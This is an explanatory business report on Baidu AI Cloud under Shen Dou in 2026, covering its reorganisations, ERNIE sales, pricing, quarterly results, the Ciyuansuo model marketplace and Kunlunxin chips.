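# Baidu AI Cloud under Shen Dou and the sale of ERNIE models to companies and government

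## Shen Dou and the structure of Baidu AI Cloud

Baidu AI Cloud Group (ACG), also called Baidu Intelligent Cloud, is the division of the Chinese internet company Baidu that sells computing power, AI models and AI agents to companies and public bodies. Shen Dou, an executive vice president of Baidu, has led it since May 2022. Baidu's other divisions include a mobile business, which runs the search engine and the Baidu App, and a group formed in January 2026 around its document library and online storage. The car industry is a typical customer of ACG. At a developer conference in May 2026, Shen said the division offers chips, cloud capacity, models and simulation platforms to support driver-assistance systems from first research to mass production (Internet Info Agency, 2026).

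ERNIE, or Wenxin in Chinese, is Baidu's family of large AI models. Baidu trains each model by using many chips to process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good enough to use. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference. Baidu pays most of the cost of training before the first sale, but it pays for inference each time a customer sends a request.

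Customers use ERNIE through Qianfan, a platform that also offers other companies' models. The customer's software sends a request to a model running on the provider's machines, and the provider usually charges by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. This arrangement is called model-as-a-service (MaaS). A customer with its own model can rent only the chips. The division's newest products are agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

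### Shen Dou's career

Shen came to the cloud business from search and advertising. According to his official Baidu biography, *Dou Shen*, he studied engineering at North China Electric Power University and Tsinghua University and earned a doctorate in computer science at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He worked in Microsoft's adCenter group, then co-founded Buzzlabs, a company that monitored and analysed social media, and sold it to CityGrid Media. He joined Baidu in 2012 and held management posts in web search, display advertising, financial services and mobile products. From 2019 he ran the mobile business as executive vice president.

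In May 2022 Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, put Shen Dou in charge of the cloud group. Shen had no comparable second post, while his predecessor, Wang Haifeng, had been running the group and serving as chief technology officer, TechNode reported. Wang stayed on as chief technology officer.

Shen has reorganised the division often. A column by Li Zhe, 虎嗅网's *百度智能云一拆三，沈抖的第三次组织手术* (2026), counts August 2026 as his third large reorganisation, after one on his arrival in 2022 and another in September 2024 that cut back the range of things the division did. (虎嗅网, or Huxiu, is a Chinese business site. It republished the column with a note that the views are the author's own.)

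### The August 2026 split

Until August 2026, a single platform products unit held Qianfan, the data platform and the general-purpose agents. The fullest account of its break-up is 魏's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, *百度智能云分拆平台产品事业部*, which relies largely on unnamed people close to Baidu. They said planning began in the second quarter and a scheme was ready in the third. Qianfan and the rest of the MaaS business then moved to the infrastructure unit, and the data platform team moved to the applications unit. The remainder became the agents unit, which was promised extra resources. The heads of all three units reported directly to Shen.

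| Unit | Head | Business | What management watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Hou Zhenyu | Computing power, Qianfan and other MaaS, and the systems on which agents run | Growth in scale, efficient use of resources |
| Agents | Yin Dawei | Baidu Dazi, a general office agent; Miaoda, which builds applications; Famou, for business decisions | Daily and monthly users, retention, paying customers, tasks completed from start to finish |
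| Applications | Ruan Yu | Yijian, Hogee, the data product Shengsuan, and projects in transport, finance and other industries | Number of industry customers, share of each solution that the unit can reuse |

The old arrangement let Baidu put together a complete chain from model to application quickly and get its general-purpose agents started. But the businesses came to need different things, and they competed for the same managers' attention. The financial result of MaaS depends on how busy the machines are, what inference costs and how much capacity customers take. Roughly the same factors decide the result of a business renting out computing power. "MaaS is essentially infrastructure," one person close to the change told 魏. With Qianfan inside the infrastructure unit, one team can manage the whole path from scheduling Kunlunxin chips, which come from a company that Baidu controls, to the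 model's answer. Large customers had previously dealt with separate computing and model teams.

The agent products, by contrast, were still changing fast, and nobody yet knew how they would make money. Yin's job was to find users, keep them and try out ways of charging, including subscriptions. A product manager in Yin's position needs to respond to users quickly and has little reason to spend the day on data platforms and server utilisation.

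Reuse was the hard target for the applications unit. Its engineers were to build and adjust systems inside customers' own operations, which the industry calls forward-deployed engineering. This is expensive if every customer gets something new, and it is profitable only if the work for one bank or road authority becomes a component for the next. A column in 虎嗅网 makes the sensible objection that Chinese tenders commonly fix a total price and go to the lowest bidder, so the supplier cannot charge for weeks of exploration on site. The column adds that such labor-intensive delivery suits large contracts, which is hard to reconcile with Ruan's other target of gaining more customers.

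The split also had a drawback. Agents still need computing power and inference from Hou's unit, and the industry applications use Yin's agents. Disputes over those resources used to arise inside the platform unit, but after August they arose between units of equal rank, and Shen was the lowest-ranking executive with authority over all of them.

The three people he appointed had different backgrounds. Hou joined Baidu in 2003 and helped to build its discussion forum and online storage service, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称百度ACG事业部迎来重大调整*. He left in 2016 for a senior post at Kingsoft Cloud, a rival provider, and returned two years later. Ruan had run Baidu's online encyclopedia and then its storage service, and had headed the applications business since August 2024. Yin was the surprising choice. According to 虎嗅网, he had worked on recommendation systems at the retailer JD.com and on search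 at Baidu, and had no experience of cloud computing before he moved to the cloud group in October 2025. That background makes more sense if the job is to win and keep users.

### The October change and the present structure

The applications unit lasted about two months. In late October Baidu AI Cloud divided its businesses among infrastructure, agents and the centre for service delivery and quality engineering, as 南都N视频's *百度智能云事业群调整，百度副总裁阮瑜出任小度科技负责人* (2026) reported. The centre was renamed the industry applications and technical services centre. Ruan moved to Xiaodu, Baidu's smart-device company, as head of its organisation, and she still reports to Shen. Xiaodu's chief executive, Li Ying, was rumoured to have left at the same time, but a person with knowledge of the matter denied the rumour to 可 (2026), in *百度智能云事业群组调整业务归属 小度科技CEO李莹离职传闻不属实*. It is unclear how Ruan and Li Ying divide the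 work at Xiaodu.

Baidu describes the result as two layers, infrastructure and agents, but this covers only the product and research teams. The industry applications centre, which also reports to Shen, now holds some of the former applications business, so the description omits much of what a bank or a transport authority deals with. The reports do not list where each product went.

This was still the structure on 9 November 2026, when 刘 (2026) reviewed a year of changes at Baidu in *不怪Robin不努力*. Nobody has reported new heads for infrastructure or agents, so Hou and Yin presumably remain in place. Baidu has continued to consolidate the agents unit, merging the team that operates Miaoda into Baidu Dazi at the end of October. The division's sales pitch has also shifted towards agents. DoNews' *智能组织时代，百度智能云为什么要重新设计一朵云？*, a promotional column from mid-November, presents a "full-stack AI cloud"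 whose purpose is to run general, specialised and custom agents inside companies.

The people who run sales are harder to identify. The head of the industry applications centre, which handles delivery, kept the job in October, but neither 南都N视频 nor 可 names that person. Coverage of the two reorganisations does not name the heads of sales or industry accounts either. The nearest public name is Jia Dianlong. BiMBA's *Baidu AI Cloud* (2025), a notice from a business school at Peking University, introduced him as deputy general manager in January 2025. He spoke there about the division's work for enterprises and government agencies. He may have changed jobs since, and the title alone does not show that he ran sales.

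### Two readings of the reorganisation

According to the column on 虎嗅网, the August split ranks businesses by how soon they earn money. In this view, computing power brings in the profit, agents provide a story about the future, and applications are still paying off past costs.

The units, their heads and the movement of Qianfan are established facts, while the targets were described by 魏's sources. One of those sources gave a similar explanation of the purpose, saying that mature business should grow in scale and new business should stay agile. Others said that infrastructure already had clear things to charge for, applications relied mainly on industry projects for revenue, and the business model for agents would be worked out once they had enough users. The plan therefore ranked the businesses by maturity, at least as people close to it understood it.

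The columnist's account of the motives is opinion. He argues that Shen put Qianfan together with the chips so that Baidu could show investors a better margin, and that the move was a demotion and a tacit admission that Baidu had stopped competing for first place in public-cloud model use. He may be right, but the operating reason that 魏 reported is enough to explain the move without assuming a retreat. The claim that Shen chose Ruan for trust ahead of expertise is also opinion.

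Baidu's own published explanation covers the October change and is much vaguer. The company told 南都N视频 that the change was a step in its development for the AI era and in the joint work of its cloud and AI businesses, and that it would speed up AI use by companies and consumers. Baidu did not mention which business earns money soonest.

The columnist had predicted that if money ran short, Baidu would first cut the business furthest from earning any, which in his scheme was agents. But the unit that disappeared in October was applications, which had paying customers. Its work continues elsewhere, but his theory still does not explain the change well. Baidu's explanation, that it assigned each business according to its nature, fits the little available evidence better.

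### Who develops ERNIE

Shen sells ERNIE but does not direct its development. In November 2025 Baidu set up two model research departments, both reporting to Robin Li. Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025) relays the company's announcement that Wu Tian would lead foundation (general-purpose) models and Jia Lei would lead applied models. TrendForce's *Baidu Reportedly Launches Its Biggest Layoffs in Years* (2025), drawing on the Chinese press, adds that the two departments oversee the ERNIE series. In July 2026, *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人*, from the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), described the same reporting line.

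Jia's department matters to Shen because it tunes specialised models for business uses, which is close to what cloud customers ask for, but it too sits outside his division. In May 2026 Baidu added a model committee over both departments. The committee's remit covers technical planning, training and the use of models in the business, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu steps up AI offensive with new model committee* (2026), which cites a Chinese report. The use of models in the business overlaps with Shen's responsibilities. Baidu described the committee's members as young researchers.

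Wu gave up the foundation models department in May 2026 and became deputy head of Baidu's research institute. Sun Tianxiang, born in 1997, took over around the beginning of July. He had led work on MOSS, an open-source chatbot model, during his doctorate at Fudan University. 赵 (2026), in *97年的孙天祥加入百度，任基础模型研发部负责人*, also credits him with proposing the concept of model-as-a-service and reports that Jia was still in charge of applied models. On 29 October a Baidu public relations manager confirmed that Wu had left the company, as 可 (2026) reported in *吴甜已离职，百度基础模型进展持续推进*. 快科技 (2026), in *入职20年 百度集团副总裁吴甜离职 97后接棒*, named Sun as the department's current head.

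Sun took over a model that had fallen behind. Insiders told 雷峰网 that data was an important cause. They said Baidu had counted the material from its search and publishing services as an asset for training, but some of it turned out to be a burden. In August, Li spoke of returning ERNIE to the first tier of foundation models, which 刘 took as an admission that it was no longer there. Shen can ask for a better model and sell other companies' models through Qianfan in the meantime, but people who report to Li decide how ERNIE is trained.

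Shen does not control all of Baidu's agents either. The document and storage group has its own office agent, Kuku AI, under Wang Ying, who reports directly to Li. Kuku AI does much the same work as Baidu Dazi, and the two had separate accounts and memberships when 虎嗅网 published its column in September. Shen has no authority to merge them.

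## How Baidu AI Cloud sells ERNIE and computing to companies

Baidu AI Cloud sells companies calls to a model, rented chips, ready-made agents, and custom agents that its engineers build. Companies that only call a model do nearly all the surrounding work themselves, while those that order a custom agent leave most of it to Baidu.

### What a company can buy

Customers call models through Qianfan, which offers more than 150 of them, and pay by the token. Baidu released its newest general model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, in November 2026. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that the model has 280 billion parameters, based on internal numbers, and that Baidu promotes it for programming and running agents.

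Baidu rents out AI chips by subscription, for training or inference, under the name GPU cloud. On the call with investors in November 2026, Baidu said its three largest GPU cloud customers had all renewed for several years, one of them for a term six times as long as its previous one. Shen said on the same call that some companies had moved AI from trials into their core business, which made computing a regular need. *AI业务收入占比又过半* (2026), a promotional article on 财新网 that uses data from Baidu, reports both statements. The renewals fit Shen's account, but they are weak evidence about ordinary customers because they cover only the three largest.

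Among the ready-made agents, Baidu Dazi does office work and Famou searches for better solutions to business problems, such as schedules and designs. Caixin Global's *Baidu Targets Enterprise Cloud Market with a Raft of Industry-Specific AI Agents* (2025) reported that the division also launched agents specifically for transport, car makers, medicine and environmental services in June 2025. According to the column on 虎嗅网, Dazi had 6.7 million monthly desktop users in July 2026, second among office agents to Tencent's WorkBuddy, which had 11.2 million.

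Custom work begins with Baidu's engineers at the customer's site. 机器之心's *AI自进化不止刷榜！百度智能云把RSI带进产业一线* (2026) describes the procedure for Famou 3.0:

1. The engineers and the customer's specialists map the process, its data and its limits, and turn the problem into a form that an algorithm can handle.
2. Famou tries many algorithms and strategies and compares the results over several rounds.
3. The best candidates go through tests in a separate environment, under rules set beforehand.
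4. A person decides whether to put the solution into production, and the new production data feeds the next round.

Famou's team accepts that it cannot grow far if every customer needs an engineer on site for long, and hopes the agent will do more of the work on its own. Baidu says its on-site engineers have covered more than 100 uses in finance, energy, manufacturing and other industries. It also says Famou has customers in 25 of China's 41 industrial categories, though a category counts if it has even one customer.

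In September 2026 Shen said that general agents could handle about 20% of companies' tasks and specialised agents 30%, while the remaining 50% would need custom agents. This split is a sales argument, not a measurement. It gives the largest share to the product that requires the most help from Baidu, and it gives customers disappointed with a general agent a reason to buy another product.

Shen made a related argument at Baidu's annual conference in November, saying the cloud was moving from serving IT systems to serving specific tasks. A purchasing decision or a production plan may need a model, company data, software tools and several agents. Shen wants Baidu to supply all of these, keep the knowledge that the customer's staff build up, and stay on to improve the process. A customer that agreed would buy more from Baidu and find it harder to leave.

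### Prices since 2024

Chinese providers sharply cut the price of model calls in 2024. That May, Baidu made two of its smaller models, ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite, free.

On 18 March 2026 Baidu AI Cloud announced that it would raise prices by 5% to 30% for AI computing and by about 30% for a type of file storage from 18 April. DoNews reported that the company gave growing demand and higher costs as the reasons. The price of every ERNIE call did not necessarily rise by the same amount, because the announced increases were for computing and storage. Baidu was still using low introductory prices for agents. A week before the announcement it had launched DuClaw, which lets customers use the agent program OpenClaw through a web page, at 17.8 yuan for the first month.

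Model calls also seem to have become more expensive across the market. The market research firm IDC put Chinese MaaS revenue at 10.63 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 889% from a year earlier, while the number of tokens rose by about 433%. Average revenue per token therefore rose by about 86%. Some of this increase could come from customers choosing more expensive models, such as those for video generation, which made up almost a third of the revenue.

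A company that sells tokens from rented machines has good reason to avoid very low prices. SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that does this, spent about 2.19 yuan for each yuan of public cloud revenue in 2025, a gross margin of minus 119%, according to 虎嗅网. Tencent, which owns its machines, has said its margin on model-as-a-service (MaaS) matches that of its cloud business as a whole. Baidu also owns much of its computing capacity, so its margin should be closer to Tencent's, although it does not publish one for Qianfan.

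At the November conference, Robin Li said company managers were complaining that they were spending more and more on tokens without any rise in revenue or profit. The promotional article on 财新网 cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 80% said AI made them more efficient but only 37% said it had helped their company's operating profit. About a fifth said their company limited its use of AI because of the running cost. This helps explain why Shen prefers to talk about completed tasks.

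### The third quarter of 2026

Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure revenue, which includes GPU cloud, was 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 94% from a year earlier. GPU cloud revenue rose 191% from a year earlier and 43% from the previous quarter. Revenue from outside customers' token use on Qianfan rose 1,159%. 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) reports these figures from Baidu's stock exchange announcement. Baidu did not publish the amounts behind the GPU cloud and token percentages.

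The rest of the company did much worse, as the figures in 凤凰网财经's *百度三季度收入持平利润大降* (2026) show. The table leaves out smaller items.

| Business | Revenue, billion yuan | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | Flat |
| Online advertising | 11.9 | −22% |
| iQiyi, the video service | 6.0 | −10% |
| Whole company | 30.8 | −1% |

Infrastructure revenue grew by about 4 billion yuan and advertising revenue fell by 3.4 billion. Revenue from AI applications, which include Baidu Dazi and products from other divisions, did not grow. In July Shen had predicted that companies would adopt agents in large numbers in the second half of the year. Third-quarter revenue shows no sign of that, though the quarter covers only half the period.

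Infrastructure revenue grew 94% year on year in the third quarter but was still about 7% below the first quarter. It had been 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter and 7.3 billion in the second, according to 虎嗅网, and Baidu did not explain the drop. Much of the apparent acceleration, from 50% growth in the second quarter to 94% in the third, came from a weaker quarter a year before. The second-quarter growth rate implies revenue of about 4.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, but revenue in the third quarter of that year was only 4.2 billion, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). Against a base of 4.9 billion, third-quarter growth would have been about 68%, which is still fast.

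Baidu told investors that profit and profit margin at its infrastructure business had both risen from the previous quarter and from a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会* (2026), but it did not say how much profit the business made. The gross margin of Baidu without iQiyi fell from 47.3% to 39.4% in a year. Both can be true because a cloud business can become more profitable and still earn less on each yuan of revenue than advertising, which lowers the average margin as cloud's share of revenue grows. Deutsche Bank had warned of this before the results, according to Morningstar's *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026). Adjusted operating profit outside iQiyi fell 56% from the previous quarter, to 1.69 billion yuan, partly because Baidu set aside money for bills it may be unable to collect.

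### An estimate of GPU cloud revenue

Baidu does not publish GPU cloud revenue in yuan, but its growth rates allow a rough estimate. 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026) reports that infrastructure revenue rose 11% from the previous quarter. The estimate assumes that GPU cloud supplied the whole increase and the rest of infrastructure revenue stayed flat.

- Infrastructure revenue in the second quarter was 8.2 ÷ 1.11, or about 7.39 billion yuan.
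- The increase was 8.2 − 7.39, or about 0.81 billion.
- If 0.81 billion was a 43% rise for GPU cloud, its second-quarter revenue was 0.81 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.88 billion.
- Its third-quarter revenue was 1.88 + 0.81, or about 2.7 billion, a third of the total.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption. Each 0.1 billion yuan of growth elsewhere in the line would lower the estimate by about 0.33 billion, and each 0.1 billion of decline would raise it by the same amount. Token revenue was growing quickly, so 2.7 billion may be too high unless another part of the business shrank.

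Baidu has disclosed only one split of its infrastructure revenue. It said on the call that GPU cloud, Kunlunxin and MaaS together made up more than half. That is more than 4.1 billion yuan, so if GPU cloud earned 2.7 billion, the other two earned at least 1.4 billion between them.

If GPU cloud revenue was the estimated 2.7 billion yuan after a 191% rise, it was about 0.9 billion a year earlier. GPU cloud would then account for about 1.8 billion of the 4 billion yuan increase in infrastructure revenue, or 44%. Baidu called GPU cloud the main driver of growth. It may have been the largest single contributor, but on this estimate more than half of the increase came from elsewhere.

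### How much of the growth is ERNIE

Infrastructure revenue is a poor measure of ERNIE's success. A customer that rents chips may run a competitor's model or its own, and a customer on Qianfan may never use ERNIE. In August 2026, Shen said MaaS was still a small share of infrastructure revenue. He expected it to bring in profit over time as use grew and each answer became cheaper to produce.

IDC's figures give a rough upper limit on Baidu's revenue from language-model calls. Large language models accounted for about 47% of MaaS revenue in the first half of 2026, or some 5 billion yuan, and Baidu ranked fourth among the sellers. The fourth-largest seller can have at most a quarter of a market, because the three above it must each have at least as much. Baidu therefore earned at most about 1.25 billion yuan from the calls. Its infrastructure revenue in the same period was 16.1 billion yuan,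 so the calls made up no more than about 8% of it, if IDC and Baidu classify the revenue in the same way. ERNIE's share was smaller still, because Qianfan also sells other companies' models.

Revenue in the whole Chinese MaaS market grew almost tenfold in the first half of the year. Baidu's 1,159% growth in the third quarter was somewhat faster, but it covers a later period and may mean only that Baidu kept up with the market.

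Baidu also earns money from ERNIE in ways that may not appear as token revenue. It installs models on customers' own machines, which 虎嗅网 describes as the core of its model business, and it can use ERNIE inside agents and custom projects. But even if Baidu had earned the full 1.25 billion from language-model calls in the third quarter alone, that would have been less than a third of the year's increase in infrastructure revenue, so computing probably accounts for most of the growth.

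A stronger model could change this. A Reuters report cited by 凤凰网财经 said some investors worry that Baidu has fallen behind Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, partly because ERNIE has not had a major upgrade. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview got a less enthusiastic response than earlier versions, although Baidu points out that the model ranked second among open models on a test of web programming.

### Market share

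IDC ranked Baidu fourth by revenue from language-model MaaS (model-as-a-service) in the first half of 2026, behind Alibaba Cloud, the model developer Zhipu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. Baidu had about 10% of calls to large models on public clouds, compared with 49.5% for Volcano Engine and 28% for Alibaba Cloud, according to a September 2026 column on 虎嗅网 that does not give the year of those shares.

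A seller with very many cheap calls will rank higher by use than by revenue. Volcano Engine had almost half of the calls in one count but came third by revenue in the other. Baidu's tenth of the calls is therefore consistent with its having the fourth-highest revenue, but neither figure can be used to infer the other, and the 10% is not Baidu's share of MaaS revenue.

Baidu's position has weakened since the first half of 2024, when it led IDC's ranking of the Chinese model-as-a-service (MaaS) market with a 32.4% share. The market has grown so fast that Baidu could lose the lead while its own sales rose many times over.

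### A laser-cutting plant and a hotel group

Baidu relies largely on customer examples to make its case for agents. The promotional article on 财新网 describes two in some detail, with results supplied by Baidu.

At Haigao Laser (海高激光), four robot arms cut one workpiece together. A technician has to assign each arm a section, set the order in which the arms start, and keep them from colliding. Famou uses production data to predict how long each operation will take, divides and orders the work, then checks the planned movements for conflicts. Baidu says designing a plan now takes about ten minutes, down from four to eight hours.

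The comparison covers only planning time. It does not show that the arms cut faster or waste less metal, and it leaves out the time engineers spent setting up the system. The value also depends on how often the plant needs a new plan, so a workshop with small, varied orders could save hours every day, while one that cuts the same part for months would save very little. So far the system has completed the whole process for a single workpiece, and the plant is still testing other types and batch production.

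The Haiwaihai Group (海外海集团) uses an agent built on Baidu Dazi to set room prices. The agent combines data from the hotels' management system and the travel site Ctrip, then proposes price changes for a group of pilot hotels. Baidu says room revenue at those hotels rose 10%.

This result is closer to what a business wants because it measures revenue rather than time saved. But Baidu does not give the number of hotels, the dates, or the baseline for the 10%. If it compared the hotels with their own earlier revenue, a holiday season or a large local event could have produced the rise. A fairer test would compare the hotels with similar ones that did not use the agent over the same weeks. It would also subtract the cost of the system, which Baidu does not give.

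Another Famou project has a better-defined comparison. LEDA Technology (立芯科技), which makes chip-design software, used Famou to tune the part of a design that distributes the timing signal. 机器之心 reported from a session at Baidu's conference that the number of rounds needed fell from 29 to 11 in one test case and from 36 to 20 in another. These are only two cases from a company speaking as Baidu's partner, but an engineer could repeat the test on another design.

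All three projects provide evidence about agents and the engineering around them, but in its accounts of the projects Baidu does not say how much choosing ERNIE over another model contributed.

### Ciyuansuo

Baidu can now also earn money from customers who prefer another company's model. Ciyuansuo, which it launched on 12 November 2026 after a month's trial, lets customers compare suppliers' prices, response times and success rates, connect through a single interface, and switch suppliers without rebuilding their software. At launch it listed more than 40 models, including ERNIE, DeepSeek, Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. The suppliers included both the models' developers and independent companies.

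The same model can run much faster through one supplier than another. When Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a task cost $0.48 and took about 9 minutes through one supplier, but cost $0.41 and took about 49 minutes through another. The cheaper service might suit a job that runs overnight, but it would be too slow for answering customers.

A supplier can also commit fraud by advertising an expensive model and secretly running a cheaper one. Before admitting a supplier, Baidu checks its credentials, tests ability, speed and availability, and compares the model's "fingerprint" with that of the genuine one. A fingerprint is generally a pattern in a model's answers that identifies it. After admission, Baidu continues with spot checks and live monitoring. Suppliers receive credit ratings for service quality, keeping their promises, security and compliance,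 and commercial conduct. Ciyuansuo warns users when a rating falls and keeps a public record, according to *百度世界大会2026* (杨, 2026).

Baidu receives service income when a customer buys a rival's model through Ciyuansuo, but it has not disclosed the rate. This lets it profit from customers who don't choose ERNIE, though presumably less than if it sold them its own model on its own machines.

Baidu sells ERNIE on Ciyuansuo while also testing and rating the companies that compete with ERNIE, though Robin Li calls the platform neutral and compares it to a stock exchange. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in 中国商报's *百度推出大模型交易所 助力企业更好使用AI* (2026), thought the platform would make choosing a model easier and cheaper for customers, but said it remained to be seen whether the platform could be fair. Baidu could address his doubt by publishing its test methods and letting an outsider check the ratings.

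Baidu reported more than 50 million calls and 700 billion tokens a day by the end of the trial. That is about 14,000 tokens per call, far more than a short question and answer would need, which suggests that much of the traffic came from long documents or agents. *百度词元所发布首日* (2026), published by 紫牛新闻, cites Baidu as saying that more than 100 further suppliers applied to join and over 1,000 customers connected on the first day after the launch. Some of those suppliers may not have been admitted, and some of the customers may not have bought anything yet.

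## Kunlunxin chips and Robin Li on computing power

Baidu AI Cloud runs AI models partly on chips designed by Kunlunxin, an AI chip company that Baidu controls. The cloud group links the chips into clusters, rents them out and runs ERNIE on them. Kunlunxin mainly supplies Baidu but has increased its sales to other companies over the past two years, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

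Baidu and Kunlunxin could not easily replace each other. Baidu is Kunlunxin's main customer, and Kunlunxin's chips reduce Shen's dependence on Nvidia, whose best chips the US government restricts, and on other Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, which runs a rival cloud.

### Ownership and management

Kunlunxin began as a chip department inside Baidu (Pandaily, *Baidu Plans Spin-Off of Kunlunxin Chip Unit for Independent Hong Kong Listing*, 2026). Ouyang Jian, previously Baidu's chief chip architect, became Kunlunxin's chief executive when Baidu separated the business in 2021. Baidu owned 59% of the company in January 2026, according to a CNBC report cited by Benzinga (2026).

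Reuters describes Kunlunxin as independently operated, and accounts of Shen's reorganisations do not list it among his units. Shen therefore seems to run Kunlunxin's most important customer rather than Kunlunxin itself.

Baidu owns 59% of Kunlunxin, so the price its cloud group pays Kunlunxin for chips matters to Baidu as a whole. If Kunlunxin charged the cloud group one yuan more, 0.41 yuan of the extra profit would belong to Kunlunxin's other shareholders. A lower price would favour Baidu at their expense, so they will have good reason to ask how the two businesses set prices, especially after a listing.

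Kunlunxin's outside sales also appear to count as AI cloud infrastructure revenue. Dolphin Research's *Baidu (Minutes)* (2025) mentions model calls and computing rental in its summary of that line, but not chips. However, the partial breakdown Baidu gave in November 2026 includes Kunlunxin. Group accounts leave out sales between a company's own parts, so Kunlunxin's contribution should consist of sales to outsiders. Some of the growth that seems attributable to Shen may therefore come from Kunlunxin, which he does not seem to run.

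### From the P800 to Tianchi

Kunlunxin started mass production of its second-generation chip in 2021 and later brought out a third generation for its P800 accelerator cards, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu weighs spinoff of AI chip unit for independent listing* (2025). In April 2025 Baidu announced a cluster of more than 30,000 P800s, which it said could train several models with hundreds of billions of parameters at the same time.

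The next chip, the M100, is for large-scale inference. Eastmoney's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026) reports that Baidu expects it to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026. In November 2025 Baidu was planning to launch it in early 2026, so it seems to be running late. Large deliveries will come only after it is ready for mass production, so cloud customers probably won't see many M100s until 2027.

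Baidu AI Cloud's main hardware project is Tianchi, a supernode, which is a group of chips linked so fast that they can work as one large machine. In September 2026 the division said that Tianchi now used Chinese technology throughout. It also said that computing centres in several parts of China had installed Tianchi on the scale of a thousand racks, and that the system supported training models with a trillion parameters. 证券时报's *百度智能云天池超节点实现全栈国产* (2026) carries the announcement, which does not give the number of chips.

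Baidu also published Tianchi's specifications for architecture, power supply, cooling, computing nodes, links and management. Other Chinese chip makers can use them to adapt their products to a whole supernode after testing a single card. If Kunlunxin is late again, Shen could use their chips in Tianchi instead. Kunlunxin may therefore have to compete for space in Baidu's own machines.

Baidu presented a larger version with 1,024 chips at its conference in November 2026, with commercial use planned for 2027. A cluster the size of the April 2025 one would need about 30 of these supernodes, with slower connections between them.

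### Why many weaker chips can replace a few strong ones

A large model needs several chips, however fast they are, because it cannot fit in one chip's memory. Once engineers have divided the work, they can make up for slower chips by adding more. Communication limits how far this works, because each chip calculates part of the result and has to exchange it with the others before the next step can begin.

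In simplified form, the time needed to produce one token is:

time = calculation time on one chip ÷ number of chips + communication time

Suppose, for illustration, that one chip would need 160 milliseconds for the calculation and that the chips must exchange results 120 times for each token.

| | 16 chips | 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10 ms | 5 ms |
| Total with fast links (0.01 ms per exchange) | 11.2 ms | 6.2 ms |
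| Total with slow links (0.1 ms per exchange) | 22 ms | 17 ms |

Doubling the number of chips nearly halves the time if the links between them are fast, but saves less than a quarter if the links are slow, and the extra chips are then idle most of the time. Real systems do somewhat worse than these figures because exchanges among more chips usually take longer. A company with weaker chips therefore has to be unusually good at connecting them, and Shen's engineers do this part of the job.

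The extra electricity use is harder to eliminate through engineering. If a weaker chip has a third of a stronger one's speed but draws two thirds of its power, three of them match the stronger chip while using twice the electricity. Linking and cooling the chips uses still more. Baidu did not give Tianchi's power consumption in its September announcement, so it is impossible to say how much extra electricity the system uses in practice.

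More chips also mean more breakdowns. If each chip in a 30,000-chip cluster failed once every five years on average, about 16 would fail every day. Engineers would need to save training progress often and replace faulty chips quickly, or the cluster would lose much of its time to restarts.

### Export controls and Baidu's supply

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it extended the limits to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It let sales resume that summer, but Chinese authorities began discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chinese cloud companies planning data centres therefore had to guess which chips both governments would allow by the time the centres opened.

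Shen told investors on a call in May 2025 that Baidu could build strong applications without the most advanced chips because it had its own chips, cloud, models and software. He also expected Chinese chips and increasingly efficient Chinese software to support the country's AI industry in the long run. The first claim is plausible for many business uses, which need a reliable model more than the best one. It is less reassuring for ERNIE, because a developer with less computing power can try fewer ideas when training a new model.

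Baidu was still using foreign hardware in November 2025, when Robin Li told investors that its infrastructure ran on a "diverse mix of domestic and international" computing resources, including its own designs, according to Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The later announcement about Tianchi covers one product line, and Baidu may well keep running the foreign chips it already owns.

Kunlunxin reduces Baidu's exposure to US policy but does not end it. It designs chips but relies on other companies to manufacture them, and US rules also restrict advanced chip manufacturing for Chinese designers. The number of chips Baidu can get from Kunlunxin therefore depends on how many those manufacturers supply.

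### The planned listing

Baidu told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 7 December 2025 that it was considering a separate listing for Kunlunxin. Kunlunxin filed a confidential application on 1 January 2026, which allowed the exchange to begin its review before the company published its accounts. Outsiders therefore could not yet compare Kunlunxin's valuation with its sales.

Baidu (2026) said it wanted the listing to show Kunlunxin's value separately, attract investors interested in AI chips and give Kunlunxin more ways to raise money. In its filing with the exchange, Baidu said Kunlunxin would remain its subsidiary and that the size of the offering was not final. The listing needed approval from the exchange's listing committee, among others.

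If Kunlunxin issued new shares amounting to a tenth of the enlarged company and Baidu bought none, Baidu's stake would fall from 59% to about 53%. Baidu would keep control, but a second issue on the same terms would take its stake below 50%.

On 28 June 2026 The Information, a technology news site, cited two unnamed sources in reporting that Kunlunxin was aiming for a valuation of $50 billion. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. An earlier fundraising had valued Kunlunxin at 21 billion yuan, about $3 billion, according to The Standard's *Baidu assesses spin off and listing of AI chip arm Kunlunxin*. The new target was about 17 times as high.

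The same report said Kunlunxin had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their share subscription. Those who agreed would get priority, according to 财联社 (2026), in *百度旗下昆仑芯科技计划在香港上市*. An investor who wanted $10 million of shares would also have to order $30 million to $70 million of chips.

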